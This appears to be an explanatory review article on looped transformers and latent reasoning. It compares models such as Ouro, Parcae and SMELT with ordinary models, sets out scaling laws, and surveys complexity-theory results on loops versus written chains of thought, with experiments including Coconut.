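Zhu and colleagues compared Ouro's base models, taken before the final imitation stage, with open models of up to 12 billion parameters. The smaller Ouro, with 1.4 billion parameters, scored 82.4 percent on MATH-500, against 59.6 for Qwen3-4B. The two tied at 71 percent on BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, and Ouro scored 6 points lower on MMLU. The larger Ouro, with 2.6 billion parameters, performed about as well as models three to five times its size. HellaSwag, in the table, tests whether a model can choose the most plausible ending for a short passage.

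| | Ouro 2.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 7.7 trillion | 36 trillion | 36 trillion | 12 trillion |
| Parameters used per token, counting every loop | 10.4 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion | 12 billion |
| Training operations (estimate) | 4.8 × 10²³ | 8.6 × 10²³ | 17.3 × 10²³ | 8.6 × 10²³ |
| MMLU | 74.6 | 73.2 | 76.6 | 72.1 |
| BBH | 80.5 | 71.1 | 77.7 | 78.4 |
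| MATH-500 | 90.9 | 59.6 | 62.3 | 83.2 |
| HellaSwag | 79.7 | 75.7 | 79.6 | 83.7 |

The training figures are rough estimates from the 6 × N × D rule, counting Ouro's parameters once per loop. Ouro 2.6B was trained on its first 3 trillion tokens as a 24-layer model with eight loops. Zhu and colleagues then duplicated its layers to make 48 and cut the loops to four. Both versions run 192 layers per token, so the compute per token stayed the same.

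Ouro 2.6B therefore uses roughly as much computation per token as a 10-billion-parameter model. When answering, it uses about 30 percent more per token than Qwen3-8B. But it trained on about a fifth as much text, so by this estimate its training took 28 percent as much computation. Gemma3-12B is the closest match in computation per token. Ouro beat it on MMLU and on the mathematics and coding tests, but scored lower on HellaSwag and on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions (66.4 percent against 72.4).

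Ouro did well for the computation it used, but its training data could explain much of that performance. The last stage of its base training included 90 billion tokens of questions with answers, some with a full chain of thought. Zhu and colleagues also let the models write out their reasoning on BBH, GSM8K, MATH-500 and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The scores on these tests therefore reflect practice at written reasoning as well as the loops.

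Marchenko, Bezrukov and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, give an idea of how much such data can matter. They trained their own model using Ouro's smaller design, ending with 100 billion tokens of questions and answers, many of them mathematical. During that final stage, its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 35 to 83 percent, though they also changed the test format. An ordinary model of the same size reached 69 percent after the same training.

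### Ordinary models trained on the same text

Zhu and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison, on a much smaller scale. They trained looped and ordinary models on the same 20 billion tokens. If a looped model ran its layers four times, the ordinary model paired with it had four times as many layers, so both did the same amount of computation. The ordinary model had the higher average benchmark score in every pair. At four loops, its lead shrank from 3.9 points to 2.5 as the looped models grew from 170 million parameters to 1.3 billion.

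Marchenko and colleagues used a larger model and more data. They trained a 24-layer looped model and two ordinary models, one with 24 layers and one with 72, on the same 310 billion tokens. The 72-layer model uses as much computation per answer as the looped model does with three loops.

| | Ordinary, 1.4 billion | Looped, 1.4 billion, three loops | Ordinary, 3.9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation, relative | 1 | About 4 | About 2.9 |
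| GSM8K | 69.1 | 81.6 | 82.8 |
| MATH | 54.1 | 63.6 | 64.5 |
| DROP (questions about a given passage) | 38.6 | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| MMLU | 46.5 | 55.9 | 58.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 17.5 | 24.3 | 28.2 |
| HellaSwag | 57.3 | 58.9 | 67.9 |

Looping provided 94 percent of the larger model's gain on DROP but only 15 percent of its gain on HellaSwag. On the two mathematics tests, the looped model came within about a point of the larger model, which stores nearly three times as many parameters. However, the looped model took 1.4 times as much computation to train as the larger model, because training always ran all four loops. The same computation could have trained the larger model on 40 percent more text. The looped model's clear advantage is memory, because it stores fewer weights than an ordinary model that uses the same computation per token and generates text equally fast.

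Marchenko and colleagues also tried eight loops. The penalty stopped improving after the third or fourth loop, and each of the last four loops changed it by about 0.01 or less. Ouro's developers had cut the loops to four for stability, and this run suggests they lost little, at least with this design.

### Worse at predicting text, better at reasoning

A looped model can predict text less well than an ordinary one and still reason better. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) trained a 24-layer model with about 1 billion parameters on 250 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of text. They compared it with models that had fewer layers, both with those layers looped to reach the same depth and with them run only once. The table gives perplexity, then accuracy in percent.

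| Model | Perplexity | Questions from memory | Questions about a given text | Math word problems | Reasoning primitives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 layers, run once | 7.40 | 11.2 | 33.9 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
| 12 layers, run once | 8.16 | 8.2 | 26.9 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| 12 layers, run twice | 7.90 | 9.3 | 30.8 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 4 layers, run once | 10.12 | 1.8 | 13.8 | 9.7 | 19.4 |
| 4 layers, run six times | 8.79 | 6.7 | 26.2 | 24.8 | 56.9 |

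The reasoning primitives are very simple puzzles. In one, the model is given "a=1, b=2, c=a, d=b" and must output the value of d. Every looped model beat the 24-layer model on these puzzles, including the one with only four layers. On math word problems, the model that runs 12 layers twice scored 5 points higher than the 24-layer model, but the four-layer model scored 4.5 points lower. All the looped models had worse perplexity than the 24-layer model and recalled fewer facts.

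Accuracy grew roughly with the logarithm of depth, whether the extra depth came from loops or new layers. On the reasoning primitives, loops raised accuracy 1.19 times as fast as new layers did. On the other kinds of task, new layers helped more.

Looping only the middle of the network removed much of the disadvantage. This model had four layers at each end and four in the middle that ran four times, so it stored 12 layers and ran 24. Its perplexity was 7.81, and it answered 11.0 percent of the questions from memory, almost as many as the 24-layer model. It also scored 56.5 percent on the reasoning primitives, but its gain on word problems disappeared.

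Saunshi and colleagues then got a similar benefit without looping. They trained the ordinary 24-layer model with an extra loss term that pushed each block of four layers to have weights similar to the next block's. Perplexity barely changed, at 7.38, but accuracy rose from 29.3 to 36.4 percent on word problems and from 47.5 to 57.2 percent on the reasoning primitives. The method depends on its settings, since a weaker term reduced accuracy on the primitives to 42.5 percent, below the score without the term. But the result suggests that some of the benefit comes from layers performing similar operations, which a developer can arrange while keeping all the parameters.

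### Storing facts and combining them

A model stores facts in its parameters, and running the same parameters again doesn't let it store more. Zhu and colleagues measured this by training small models (1 million to 40 million parameters) on invented biographies of up to 500,000 people. Each biography gave details such as a birth date, a university and an employer, chosen at random so that a model could learn them only by memorization.

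Zhu and colleagues calculated how many bits a model had stored from the probabilities it gave to the correct details about people. It stored about 2 bits per parameter, whether it looped once or four times. One person's details, not counting the name, amount to about 47.6 bits, so a model with 1 million parameters can hold the details of roughly 42,000 people.

Loops did help models combine what they had learned. In one test, a model had to work out an arithmetic expression such as (a × b) + (c − d) and give the remainder after dividing the result by 23, without writing any steps. All the models in the table run 12 layers in sequence.

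| Model | 10 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 layers, run once | 93.6 | 94.4 | 34.8 |
| 6 layers, run twice | 93.4 | 88.5 | 35.1 |
| 3 layers, run four times | 97.9 | 95.8 | 92.2 |
| 2 layers, run six times | 98.1 | 96.3 | 78.0 |

The models have the same depth, so depth alone can't explain the difference at 24 operations. The method was probably easier for the looped models with few layers to learn. A looped model can learn multiplication once and use it in every loop, while an ordinary model has to learn it separately in each layer that might need it. Zhu and colleagues suggest a similar explanation. But they report the best of three runs for each model, so the table does not show how often training succeeded.

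Zhu and colleagues also tested questions that chain three invented facts, such as who taught a colleague of a person's instructor. A six-layer model looped four times learned to answer these from fewer examples than the same model without loops. It also learned faster than an ordinary 24-layer model, which uses about the same amount of computation. But in one comparison the 24-layer model did hardly better than an ordinary six-layer model, which Zhu and colleagues acknowledge could be due to chance or too little tuning. That possibility makes the equal-computation result less convincing than the one on arithmetic.

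The same division partly appears on MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. Between one loop and four, the smaller Ouro's accuracy rose from 31 to 79 percent in elementary mathematics and from 24 to 58 percent in formal logic, but only from 36 to 39 percent on global facts. Other subjects fit the division less well, with accuracy rising from 42 to 84 percent in high-school psychology but only from 27 to 36 percent in abstract algebra. Ouro stopped after one loop is also a poor stand-in for an ordinary model, because it was not trained to rely on its first loop alone.

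### The value of one more loop

The experiments so far compare models at one or a few sizes. A scaling law uses many smaller training runs to predict how the penalty changes as developers add computation. The usual form, from the 2022 Chinchilla study by Hoffmann and colleagues, is

penalty = E + A / Nᵅ + B / Dᵝ

where N and D are the numbers of parameters and training tokens, as before, and the other letters are constants chosen to fit the runs. E is the part of the penalty that no amount of scale removes.

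Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, adapted this law to loops. They replaced N with

N once + rᵠ × N looped

where r is the loop count, and the parameters fall into those the model uses once and those it loops. If φ were 1, running a block four times would be as good as having four different blocks. If φ were 0, the extra runs would add nothing. They trained 116 models with one, two, four or eight loops, always running 20 layers in total, so that models of the same width did about the same computation per token. The best fit was φ = 0.46, with a 95 percent interval from 0.41 to 0.53.

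A model with two layers at each end and a middle block of four layers that runs four times stores 8 layers but runs 20. Repeating the middle block makes it worth about 1.9 times its four layers (4 to the power 0.46), so the model predicts text about as well as one with 11 or 12 different layers. In the researchers' example, a looped model with 410 million parameters performs as well as an ordinary one with 580 million, but takes as much computation to train as an ordinary one with 1 billion.

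More loops made the disadvantage larger. At the best model size for each compute budget, the looped model's loss was 0.03 to 0.06 higher than the ordinary model's with two loops and 0.09 to 0.12 higher with eight. When Schwethelm and colleagues trained a pair of models with about 20 times the computation of their largest earlier runs, the four-loop model's loss was still 0.061 higher, which is about 6 percent higher perplexity.

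The value of a loop depends on the design. Running the backward pass through only the last loops, as Huginn and Parcae do, lowered φ to 0.38. Letting the model carry several parallel hidden states from loop to loop raised it to 0.65, though a loop was still worth less than a new layer.

### Parcae: loops when the model cannot grow

A developer may be unable to add layers to a model, for example because it has to fit on a phone. Prairie and colleagues studied this case with Parcae, their looped model that limits how fast the hidden state can grow. They kept the size at 140 million or 370 million parameters and divided each training budget between more loops and more text. For each budget, they fitted a curve to the final losses and took its lowest point as the best loop count. They then fitted a power law to the best loop counts across budgets.

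The best number of loops grows as computation to the power 0.40, and the best number of tokens as computation to the power 0.78. With ten times the computation, a developer should therefore use about 2.5 times as many loops and 6 times as many tokens. The product of these is more than ten, but only the middle third of the layers repeats, so 2.5 times as many loops takes less than 2.5 times the computation per token.

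At the largest computation budgets, looping beat putting all the computation into text. On Core, a collection of language tests, the 140-million-parameter model scored 16.2 with ten loops and 15.0 without looping. The 370-million-parameter model scored 20.1 with six loops and 18.1 without looping. At the smallest budget for each size, the model without looping scored higher.

The ordinary model is a weak baseline at those large budgets. By the 6 × N × D rule, the 140-million-parameter model without loops would train on about 76 billion tokens, or more than 500 per parameter. Chinchilla's recommendation is about 20, and a developer who could choose the model's size would build a larger one long before reaching 500. Parcae's law and Schwethelm and colleagues' law are therefore compatible. Adding layers is a better use of computation than looping, but when the model's size is fixed, looping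 can be better than training on more text.

Prairie and colleagues also report that a Parcae model with 770 million parameters scores 25.1 on Core, nearly matching the 25.5 of an ordinary model with 1.3 billion. The Parcae model runs its middle third eight times, so for each token it does about 3.3 times the layer computation of an ordinary model its size and roughly twice that of the larger model.

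### SMELT: equal computation, parameters and memory

At equal computation, Schwethelm and colleagues' looped models had fewer parameters than the ordinary ones, which may explain their disadvantage better than the looping does. *SMELT* (2026), by researchers at Tsinghua University, ByteDance and elsewhere, separates these two effects with mixture-of-experts models. Each layer in these models contains many feed-forward blocks, called experts, but sends each token through only a few of them (eight in *SMELT*). Adding experts therefore adds parameters with almost no extra computation per token.

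This makes it possible to offset the extra computation of a loop without losing parameters overall. In one pair, the ordinary model has 12 layers, a width of 1,280 and 192 experts per layer. The looped model runs its middle six layers twice, which makes 18 layers in sequence. The researchers cut its width to 1,056 to offset the computation added by the six extra layers, then raised the number of experts per layer to 288 to restore the parameters lost by narrowing it. They also adjusted the attention heads to keep the key-value cache about the same size. The looped model uses 2.9 percent more computation per token than the ordinary one and has 0.4 percent more parameters, and their cache sizes are within 4 percent of each other.

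They chose the design by testing models of this scale. The ordinary model had a penalty of 1.945, and running the middle half twice lowered it to 1.926. Looping all the layers, as Ouro does, gave 1.932. Running the middle half three or four times gave 1.939 and 1.936, worse than running it twice, because each extra loop required a narrower model.

To see how the advantage changes with scale, the researchers trained looped and ordinary models at four sizes, up to 54 billion parameters outside the token lookup and output steps. At each size, they tried four settings for the share of parameters each token uses, and they recorded the penalty after six different amounts of training. This gave 96 results for each design. They left out the 24 from the setting in which the ordinary model uses all its parameters for every token, because including them made the fit worse. They then fitted a separate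 law to each design's remaining 72 results:

penalty = E + A × (1 − S)ᵇ / Fᵃ + K / Dᶜ

F is the computation per token, D is the number of training tokens, and S is the share of parameters left unused for each token. Because all six constants can differ between the designs, the fit allows the effect of looping to vary with scale.

The researchers used these laws to calculate the lowest penalty each design could reach with a given budget, and how much computation looping would save at the same penalty. The table shows the range across three values of S. The last row is an extrapolation, since the largest run used 2.2 × 10²¹ operations.

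| Training budget, in operations | Computation saved by looping | Widest 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 6.8 to 10.0 percent | 1 to 22 percent |
| 10²¹ | 14.7 to 18.0 percent | 8 to 28 percent |
| 10²² | 19.6 to 23.5 percent | 0 to 51 percent |

A saving of 14.7 percent means that an ordinary model would need about 1.17 times as much computation to predict text equally well. Under the law, the best split of the budget between model size and text is nearly the same as for an ordinary model. Looping also raised benchmark scores by more than expected from the lower penalty. The looped model scored higher on Core in 83 of 96 matched pairs, and on MMLU in 29 of the 30 pairs in which the ordinary model scored well above chance.

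This is the best evidence that looping gains something beyond extra computation, but the gain is modest and comes from only one extra pass through half the layers. The largest training run also used about 1/200 of the computation estimated for Ouro 2.6B. The looped model may also be slower for the same number of operations, because it has to run 50 percent more layers one after another.

Other groups have also found gains in large mixture-of-experts models. According to *SMELT*'s survey, LoopMoE at 9 billion parameters beat an ordinary model on all nine benchmarks. The two models had equal parameters and computation per token, but LoopMoE used a larger cache. Gao and colleagues compared looped and ordinary models of 6 and 20 billion parameters at equal training time rather than equal operations. The looped models still did better, and two loops again worked best.

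### Looped models released in 2026

Developers have also begun to release looped models for general use. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) describes an open model for coding, office work and tool use, with 3 billion parameters, not counting those in the token lookup and output steps. Its developers pretrained it from scratch on 28 trillion tokens, more than three times as many as Ouro. According to Raschka in *looped depth sharing*, it runs the same 22 layers twice and has no exit gate. By the same rough estimate as before, its pretraining took about 10²⁴ operations, twice as many as Ouro 2.6B's.

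Nanbeige reports that the base model outperforms Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma4-E4B across a broad range of benchmarks. As with Ouro, these models were trained on different data, so the result shows that a looped model can be competitive but does not isolate the effect of the loop. Running 3 billion parameters twice also takes more computation per token than running 4 billion once.

One user asked why the model was much slower and needed much more memory than Qwen3.5-4B. Nanbeige replied that the series aims for the best quality at a fixed number of parameters. It said that looping and keeping separate attention values for each run improve quality but slow the model down. Its next model, Nanbeige4.5, will loop only some of its layers and run the rest once, much like the designs that did best in the tests by Saunshi and colleagues and in *SMELT*.

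## Which problems need hidden depth, and which need written steps?

In Zhu and colleagues' tests, some looped models solved long arithmetic expressions that an ordinary model of the same depth mostly got wrong. But such an experiment only shows what a model learned in a particular training run. To find out what a design could do with ideal weights, researchers use complexity theory, which studies how the resources a problem requires grow with its size. The main result is that the best design depends on how much of the work must be done in sequence.

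### What a fixed number of layers can do

A model can check whether more than half the digits in a string are 1s by looking at all of them at once. Finding the order of five objects after a long series of shuffles is harder, because the effect of each shuffle depends on the order before it.

Theorists make this difference precise with circuits, which are networks of simple gates such as AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. Gates at the same level work simultaneously, and the circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys proofs that a constant-depth circuit can reproduce a transformer's forward pass. A longer input makes the circuit wider but no deeper. The problems that such circuits can solve with a reasonable number of gates form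 a class called TC⁰.

Most theorists believe, but no one has proved, that TC⁰ excludes the shuffling problem and the problem of deciding whether two points in a network are connected. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, TC⁰ might even contain every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Most of the limits below therefore depend on widely accepted but unproved conjectures.

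A looped model stays within TC⁰ unless its number of loops grows with the length of the input. Ouro's loops let it handle longer inputs than a single pass would, but they give it 96 layers in sequence regardless of the question's length, so it stays within TC⁰.

In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained four-layer transformers on series of 8 to 128 shuffles. Models that wrote down the running order after each shuffle were always right, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased this chain of thought before the answer. Models trained without a chain failed once the series became too long, though deeper models handled longer series. The researchers also prove that filler tokens cannot replace the content of the chain on such tasks, regardless of training.

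### How many written steps are enough?

Each written token goes back in at the bottom layer, so a longer chain of thought adds more depth. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this helps for chains of different lengths. In the table, n is the input length, and the middle column omits constant factors.

| Written steps | Steps when n is 1,000 | What the model can solve |
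|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| log n | 10 | Little or nothing more |
| n | 1,000 | Tracking anything with a fixed number of possible states, such as the order of five objects |
| n² | 1 million | Whether two points in a network are connected |
| Any fixed power of n | 1 billion for n³ | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

The proof has the model imitate a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token the model writes records one move of the machine, including the symbol it wrote and the direction in which it moved. To find the symbol now under the machine's head, the model does three things:

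1. It adds up all the past movements to get the current position on the tape.
2. It finds the last time the machine was at that position.
3. It reads what the machine wrote there.

Attention can do all of this in a fixed number of layers, so t written steps can carry out t steps of the machine's computation. This makes written reasoning extremely general in principle, but Merrill and Sabharwal point out that in practice a large model probably couldn't run for as many steps as some of these problems require.

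### Doubling the reach with each loop

Looped models can solve some of these problems in far fewer rounds. Suppose points 0 to 16 form a chain, each linked to the next, and the model must determine whether point 0 leads to point 16. Following one link per written step takes 16 steps. A looped model can instead store a pointer at every point and update all the pointers at once. In each loop, it replaces each point's pointer with the one stored at the point it leads to.

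| | Links covered by each pointer | Where point 0's pointer leads |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | Point 1 |
| After loop 1 | 2 | Point 2 |
| After loop 2 | 4 | Point 4 |
| After loop 3 | 8 | Point 8 |
| After loop 4 | 16 | Point 16 |

In the fourth loop, for example, point 0's pointer leads to point 8, and point 8's pointer leads to point 16. A chain of 1,024 links would take 10 loops or 1,024 written steps.

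Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) prove in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that a looped transformer can do this for any network if the number of loops grows with the logarithm of the number of points. One pointer per point isn't enough when paths branch, so their model records, for every pair of points, whether a path of up to a certain length connects them. To double that length, one layer checks every possible midpoint for every pair, and a second layer checks whether any midpoint worked.

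This saves time but takes a lot of space, because the model needs n³ filler tokens to hold the midpoint checks, or 4,913 for 17 points. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that 32 layers are enough for a network of 128 points, which would need about 2 million filler tokens. By the same formula, 80 layers are enough for 2.1 billion points, but that would need about 10²⁸ filler tokens, so space would limit the model long before depth did.

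The shuffling problem takes much less space. A model can combine neighboring shuffles in pairs, then keep combining the results in pairs, so 64 shuffles take six rounds. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction for an ordinary transformer, doubling the number of shuffles adds four layers.

They also trained ordinary transformers on this problem and measured the longest series of shuffles each could follow with at least 95 percent accuracy. Each doubling of that length took about 4.8 more layers, close to the theoretical figure. Width helped much less. Doubling the width of a six-layer model added only about seven shuffles. They used the best of several training runs at each size, so a typical run may do worse.

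The same number of written steps would help much less, because ten written tokens add only ten new positions, while ten loops can update every position ten times. But some problems, such as computing the output of an arbitrary circuit where each gate may depend on the one before it, don't seem to have a shortcut like doubling. If the standard conjectures hold, a model whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the input length cannot solve every such problem. It would need a long written chain or a comparable number of loops.

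### Loops follow depth, and written steps follow size

Xu and Sato (2025), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, generalize this. They represent a computation as a graph in which each node is an operation and arrows show which results it uses. Adding 16 numbers in pairs takes 15 additions in four levels of 8, 4, 2 and 1, so the graph has size 15 and depth 4.

A written chain can work through the graph one node at a time, so its length grows with the graph's size. A looped model or a model with continuous thoughts can compute all the nodes on a level together, so the number of loops or thoughts grows with the graph's depth. The hidden states must be large enough to hold all the results on a level, so Xu and Sato let the model's width grow with the problem's size.

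They show that (log n)ᵏ loops can solve exactly the problems in TCᵏ, the class solvable by circuits up to (log n)ᵏ gates deep. The same number of written steps can solve only problems in the next class down, TCᵏ⁻¹. If the two classes differ, as most theorists expect, loops can solve more problems than the same number of written steps.

Their experiments with small models fit this pattern. On a task with 64 shuffles, a looped model scored 0.8 percent with four loops and 100 percent with six, the number expected if the model combines shuffles in pairs. A model that reasoned in writing scored 0.8 percent with 16 steps and 100 percent with 32. On some tasks, though, written reasoning was more accurate with enough steps. For edit distance, the smallest cost of turning one string into another, eight loops gave 90.7 percent accuracy and 64 written steps gave 94.8 percent.

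A loop and a written step don't take the same amount of computation. Six loops over 64 symbols update 384 positions, while reading the symbols once and writing 32 tokens updates 96. Xu and Sato defend the comparison on grounds of speed, arguing that a loop over the whole input uses the hardware better than writing one token at a time.

In principle, a looped model with enough loops and spare positions can do as well as written steps on problems with a single definite answer. Saunshi and colleagues prove that T loops can simulate T written steps. The simulation needs one loop per step, so Ouro's four loops could not replace a chain of 1,000 tokens this way.

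### What random sampling adds

Written reasoning has an advantage on some problems where randomness helps, because a model usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities. Suppose a model has to estimate how many of the roughly 1 million possible settings of 20 switches turn on a light. It could write down 1,000 random settings and check each one. If 230 of them work, it would estimate that about 23 percent of all settings do. This simple sampling fails when working settings are very rare, but more careful random methods still give good estimates for some problems.

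For some counting problems, researchers know efficient random methods for estimating the answer but no efficient fixed ones. Xu and Sato prove that a written chain can carry out these random methods. Latent reasoning, as they define it, involves no randomness until the model writes part of its answer, so it would have to find the estimate by a fixed method. If no efficient fixed method exists for some of these problems, then written reasoning can solve problems that latent reasoning cannot solve even with a polynomial number of loops.

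The same difference affects how evenly a model can sample from many solutions. Suppose there are 40 valid ways to color a map, of which 30 make the first country red and 10 make it blue. To pick each coloring with equal probability, the model has to start with red three times out of four, so it needs a good estimate of how many colorings follow from each choice. In Xu and Sato's experiment, the model that wrote out its steps covered the valid colorings more evenly, while the looped model concentrated on a smaller set of them.

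However, this advantage comes from the randomness, not the words. A developer could add noise to the hidden states, as Tang and colleagues did for reinforcement learning. Huginn's random starting state gives little of this benefit, because its training encourages the same result from any start. Ouro's Thinking versions both loop and write out their reasoning, so they can also use random sampling.

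### How much a token and a hidden state can carry

A hidden state can hold far more information than a token. Ouro has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, so one token can carry at most log₂ 49,152, or about 15.6 bits. The smaller Ouro model's hidden state has 2,048 numbers. At 16 bits each, they can hold 32,768 bits, as many as about 2,100 tokens.

But a model cannot use most of this space to store separate facts. Later layers have to respond reliably to what the state contains, so two states that differ only in the last digits of a few numbers will usually have the same effect. If a model could reliably distinguish only two values of each number, the state would carry 2,048 bits. The model also needs part of the state for other tasks, such as keeping track of grammar and predicting the next word.

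Written tokens also accumulate, whereas a loop overwrites its state. Zhang (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers*, compares designs by how many bits they carry from one step to the next:

- **A written chain** carries about 15.6 bits per token in Ouro's vocabulary, so 1,000 tokens carry up to 15,600 bits.
- **A loop over the whole text** carries a hidden state for every token. With a 500-token question, the smaller Ouro would carry about 16 million bits.
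- **A compressed loop** carries only a few hidden states, however long the question is.

Zhang proves that running a compressed loop for longer adds computation time but no memory. If the loop's memory grows much more slowly than the input, it cannot solve some problems that a long written chain can, again assuming a standard conjecture. This proof does not apply to Ouro and Huginn, which keep a state for every token. But a looped model's workspace still depends on the length of the text. A very hard problem may take only 20 words to state, and more loops would not add positions for intermediate results, whereas written steps or filler tokens would.

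### Several paths in one hidden state

A chain of thought usually has to explore one path at a time, because each token names one thing. A continuous thought might hold several paths at once, which researchers call superposition. In *Reasoning by Superposition*, Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) prove that this can work for finding paths in a graph. Their two-layer transformer receives a list of links, a starting point and two possible destinations, only one of which can be reached from the starting point.

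Suppose A links to B and C, B links to D, and C links to E. The search starts from the vector for A and goes as follows:

1. The first layer stores the two ends of each link together, so that the model can look up a link by its starting point.
2. In the second layer, the current thought attends to every link that starts from a point it contains. It adds the points at the other ends, which here are B and C.
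3. The feed-forward block removes noise and gives all the points equal weight. The next thought is now a scaled sum of the vectors for A, B and C.
4. Another round adds D and E together.
5. At the end, the model checks which of the two destinations is present in the sum.

The number of thoughts needed depends on the length of the shortest path between the two connected points that are farthest apart, not on the number of branches.

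Written search takes more steps because it must handle the branches separately. In the version that *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) describes, the model takes one point at a time and each time writes an entry for every one of the n points, recording which it has visited and which are still waiting. This takes on the order of n² steps. Zhu, Hao and colleagues did not prove that written search needs that many steps. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) proves that written search needs at least on the order of the number of links times the logarithm of the number of points. The proof doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture, but it applies to a simplified transformer in which each attention head looks at only one position.

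The superposition proof requires every token's vector to be at right angles to every other, so that the model can tell exactly which ones are in the sum. A state of 2,048 numbers can hold at most 2,048 such vectors, but Ouro's vocabulary has 49,152 tokens. A real model could use vectors that are nearly at right angles, but they would interfere more as it added more points together.

Zhu, Hao and colleagues trained a two-layer model from scratch to reason without writing out its steps, and it solved nearly all problems with three or four links. Models that reasoned in writing solved about 75 percent with two layers and 83 percent with 12, while guessing would solve 50 percent. The first model's unwritten thoughts contained several reachable points, although its training examples showed only one correct path.

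Pretrained models have not shown the same ability. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, fine-tuned GPT-2 with Coconut, which replaces written steps with continuous thoughts. The model scored 99 percent on similar problems with or without the thoughts. It had learned to find the answer in a single pass. By contrast, removing the thoughts from a two-layer model trained from scratch cut its accuracy from 94.5 to 13.8 percent.

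Soft Thinking feeds a pretrained model a weighted mixture of tokens at each step. When tested in a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, the mixtures were usually close to a single token, with only about a quarter of a bit of uncertainty. Replacing a mixture with its most likely token barely changed the model's hidden states.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues attribute this partly to pretraining, which rewards a model for settling on one next token. When they fed a 1-billion-parameter model equal mixtures of random tokens, its final layer favored one token more strongly the longer the model had been pretrained. Width also mattered. Among models with about 15 million parameters trained from scratch, a 2-layer model with a width of 768 scored 96 percent, compared with 72 percent for a 12-layer model with a width of 320.

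These tests did not cover looped models or models that learn continuous thoughts during pretraining, such as the one by Zeng and colleagues. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also question whether mixing tokens is the right goal. A mixture of two kinds of bracket, for example, represents only uncertainty about punctuation. To explore several solutions at once, a model would have to combine whole lines of reasoning.

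### What the proofs assume

The results depend on idealized models. In *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) compared many of the idealizations and found that numerical precision and depth matter most once a model has enough filler tokens, while width and the exact form of attention matter little.

**Precision** is the number of bits in each number the model computes with. Most of the proofs let it grow with the logarithm of the input's length, which is enough to count positions. This assumption is close to practice, since sixteen bits are enough to count 65,536 positions. If precision stays fixed while the input grows without limit, an ordinary transformer can no longer count, so it can't tell whether most of the digits in a long string are 1s.

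**Padding** means adding filler tokens so the model can do more work in parallel. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) proves that with enough padding, looped transformers can solve exactly the problems in TCᵏ, using about (log n)ᵏ loops. The padding required can be very large, as in the network example. The construction also uses some attention heads that can look at later positions, which attention heads in a standard language model can't do.

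**Uniformity** concerns whether one model has to handle inputs of every length. Xu and Sato allow a different model for each length, which can make a design look unrealistically powerful because each model could have the right answer for its length built in. Svete and colleagues note that such a family of models could even solve problems that no computer program can. Merrill and Sabharwal's proofs about loops use the same weights for every length, so the advantage of loops does not depend on varying the model with length.

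All of these proofs concern what a model can express. If a design cannot compute something, no training will change that, but a proof that suitable weights exist does not mean that training will find them. Training sometimes does find them, as when Saunshi and colleagues trained a single layer, looped six times, to follow 32 jumps through a string of letters with 99.5 percent accuracy. Six rounds are too few to follow the jumps one by one, so the model had probably learned to combine them, much as the doubling method does. Xu and Sato found looped models easier to train than Coconut, but some tasks still required training on a planned sequence of problems. Both groups trained their models on examples of the task itself, whereas Ouro would have to learn such methods mostly from general text.

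## Does latent reasoning match written reasoning in practice?

To compare latent and written reasoning directly, researchers train one copy of a pretrained model to write out its reasoning and another to reason in hidden states, then give both the same questions. They have mostly used grade-school word problems, which take only a few written steps. On these problems, the best latent methods now come close to the accuracy of models trained on the same written solutions, and they answer faster.

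### Coconut: replacing written steps one at a time

Coconut, which researchers at Meta introduced in December 2024, first trains a model on ordinary written solutions and then removes the written steps in stages. If one continuous thought replaces each step, training on a three-step solution goes like this:

| Stage | What follows the question |
|---|---|
| 0 | Step 1, step 2, step 3, answer |
| 1 | Thought, step 2, step 3, answer |
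| 2 | Thought, thought, step 3, answer |
| 3 | Thought, thought, thought, answer |

The usual next-token penalty applies only to the remaining text, so a thought doesn't have to preserve the step it replaced as long as it helps the model predict what comes next.

Coconut did best on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles that require finding a path through many linked statements. According to *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, a GPT-2 model trained to write out the path often used links that did not exist or reached the wrong conclusion. Coconut made fewer of these mistakes as latent thoughts replaced more of the written steps.

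But the latent thoughts may not have been responsible for this result. In *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model using Coconut and three later methods, then reduced the number of thoughts before the answer. On ProsQA, Coconut was about as accurate with no thoughts as with the full number. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found much the same on similar problems.

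The two results are compatible because in the original experiment, a model with fewer thoughts wrote out the rest of the path, while the models that Cui and colleagues tested answered directly. Coconut may have learned to answer these puzzles in one pass, which avoids the mistakes a small model makes when it writes out a path.

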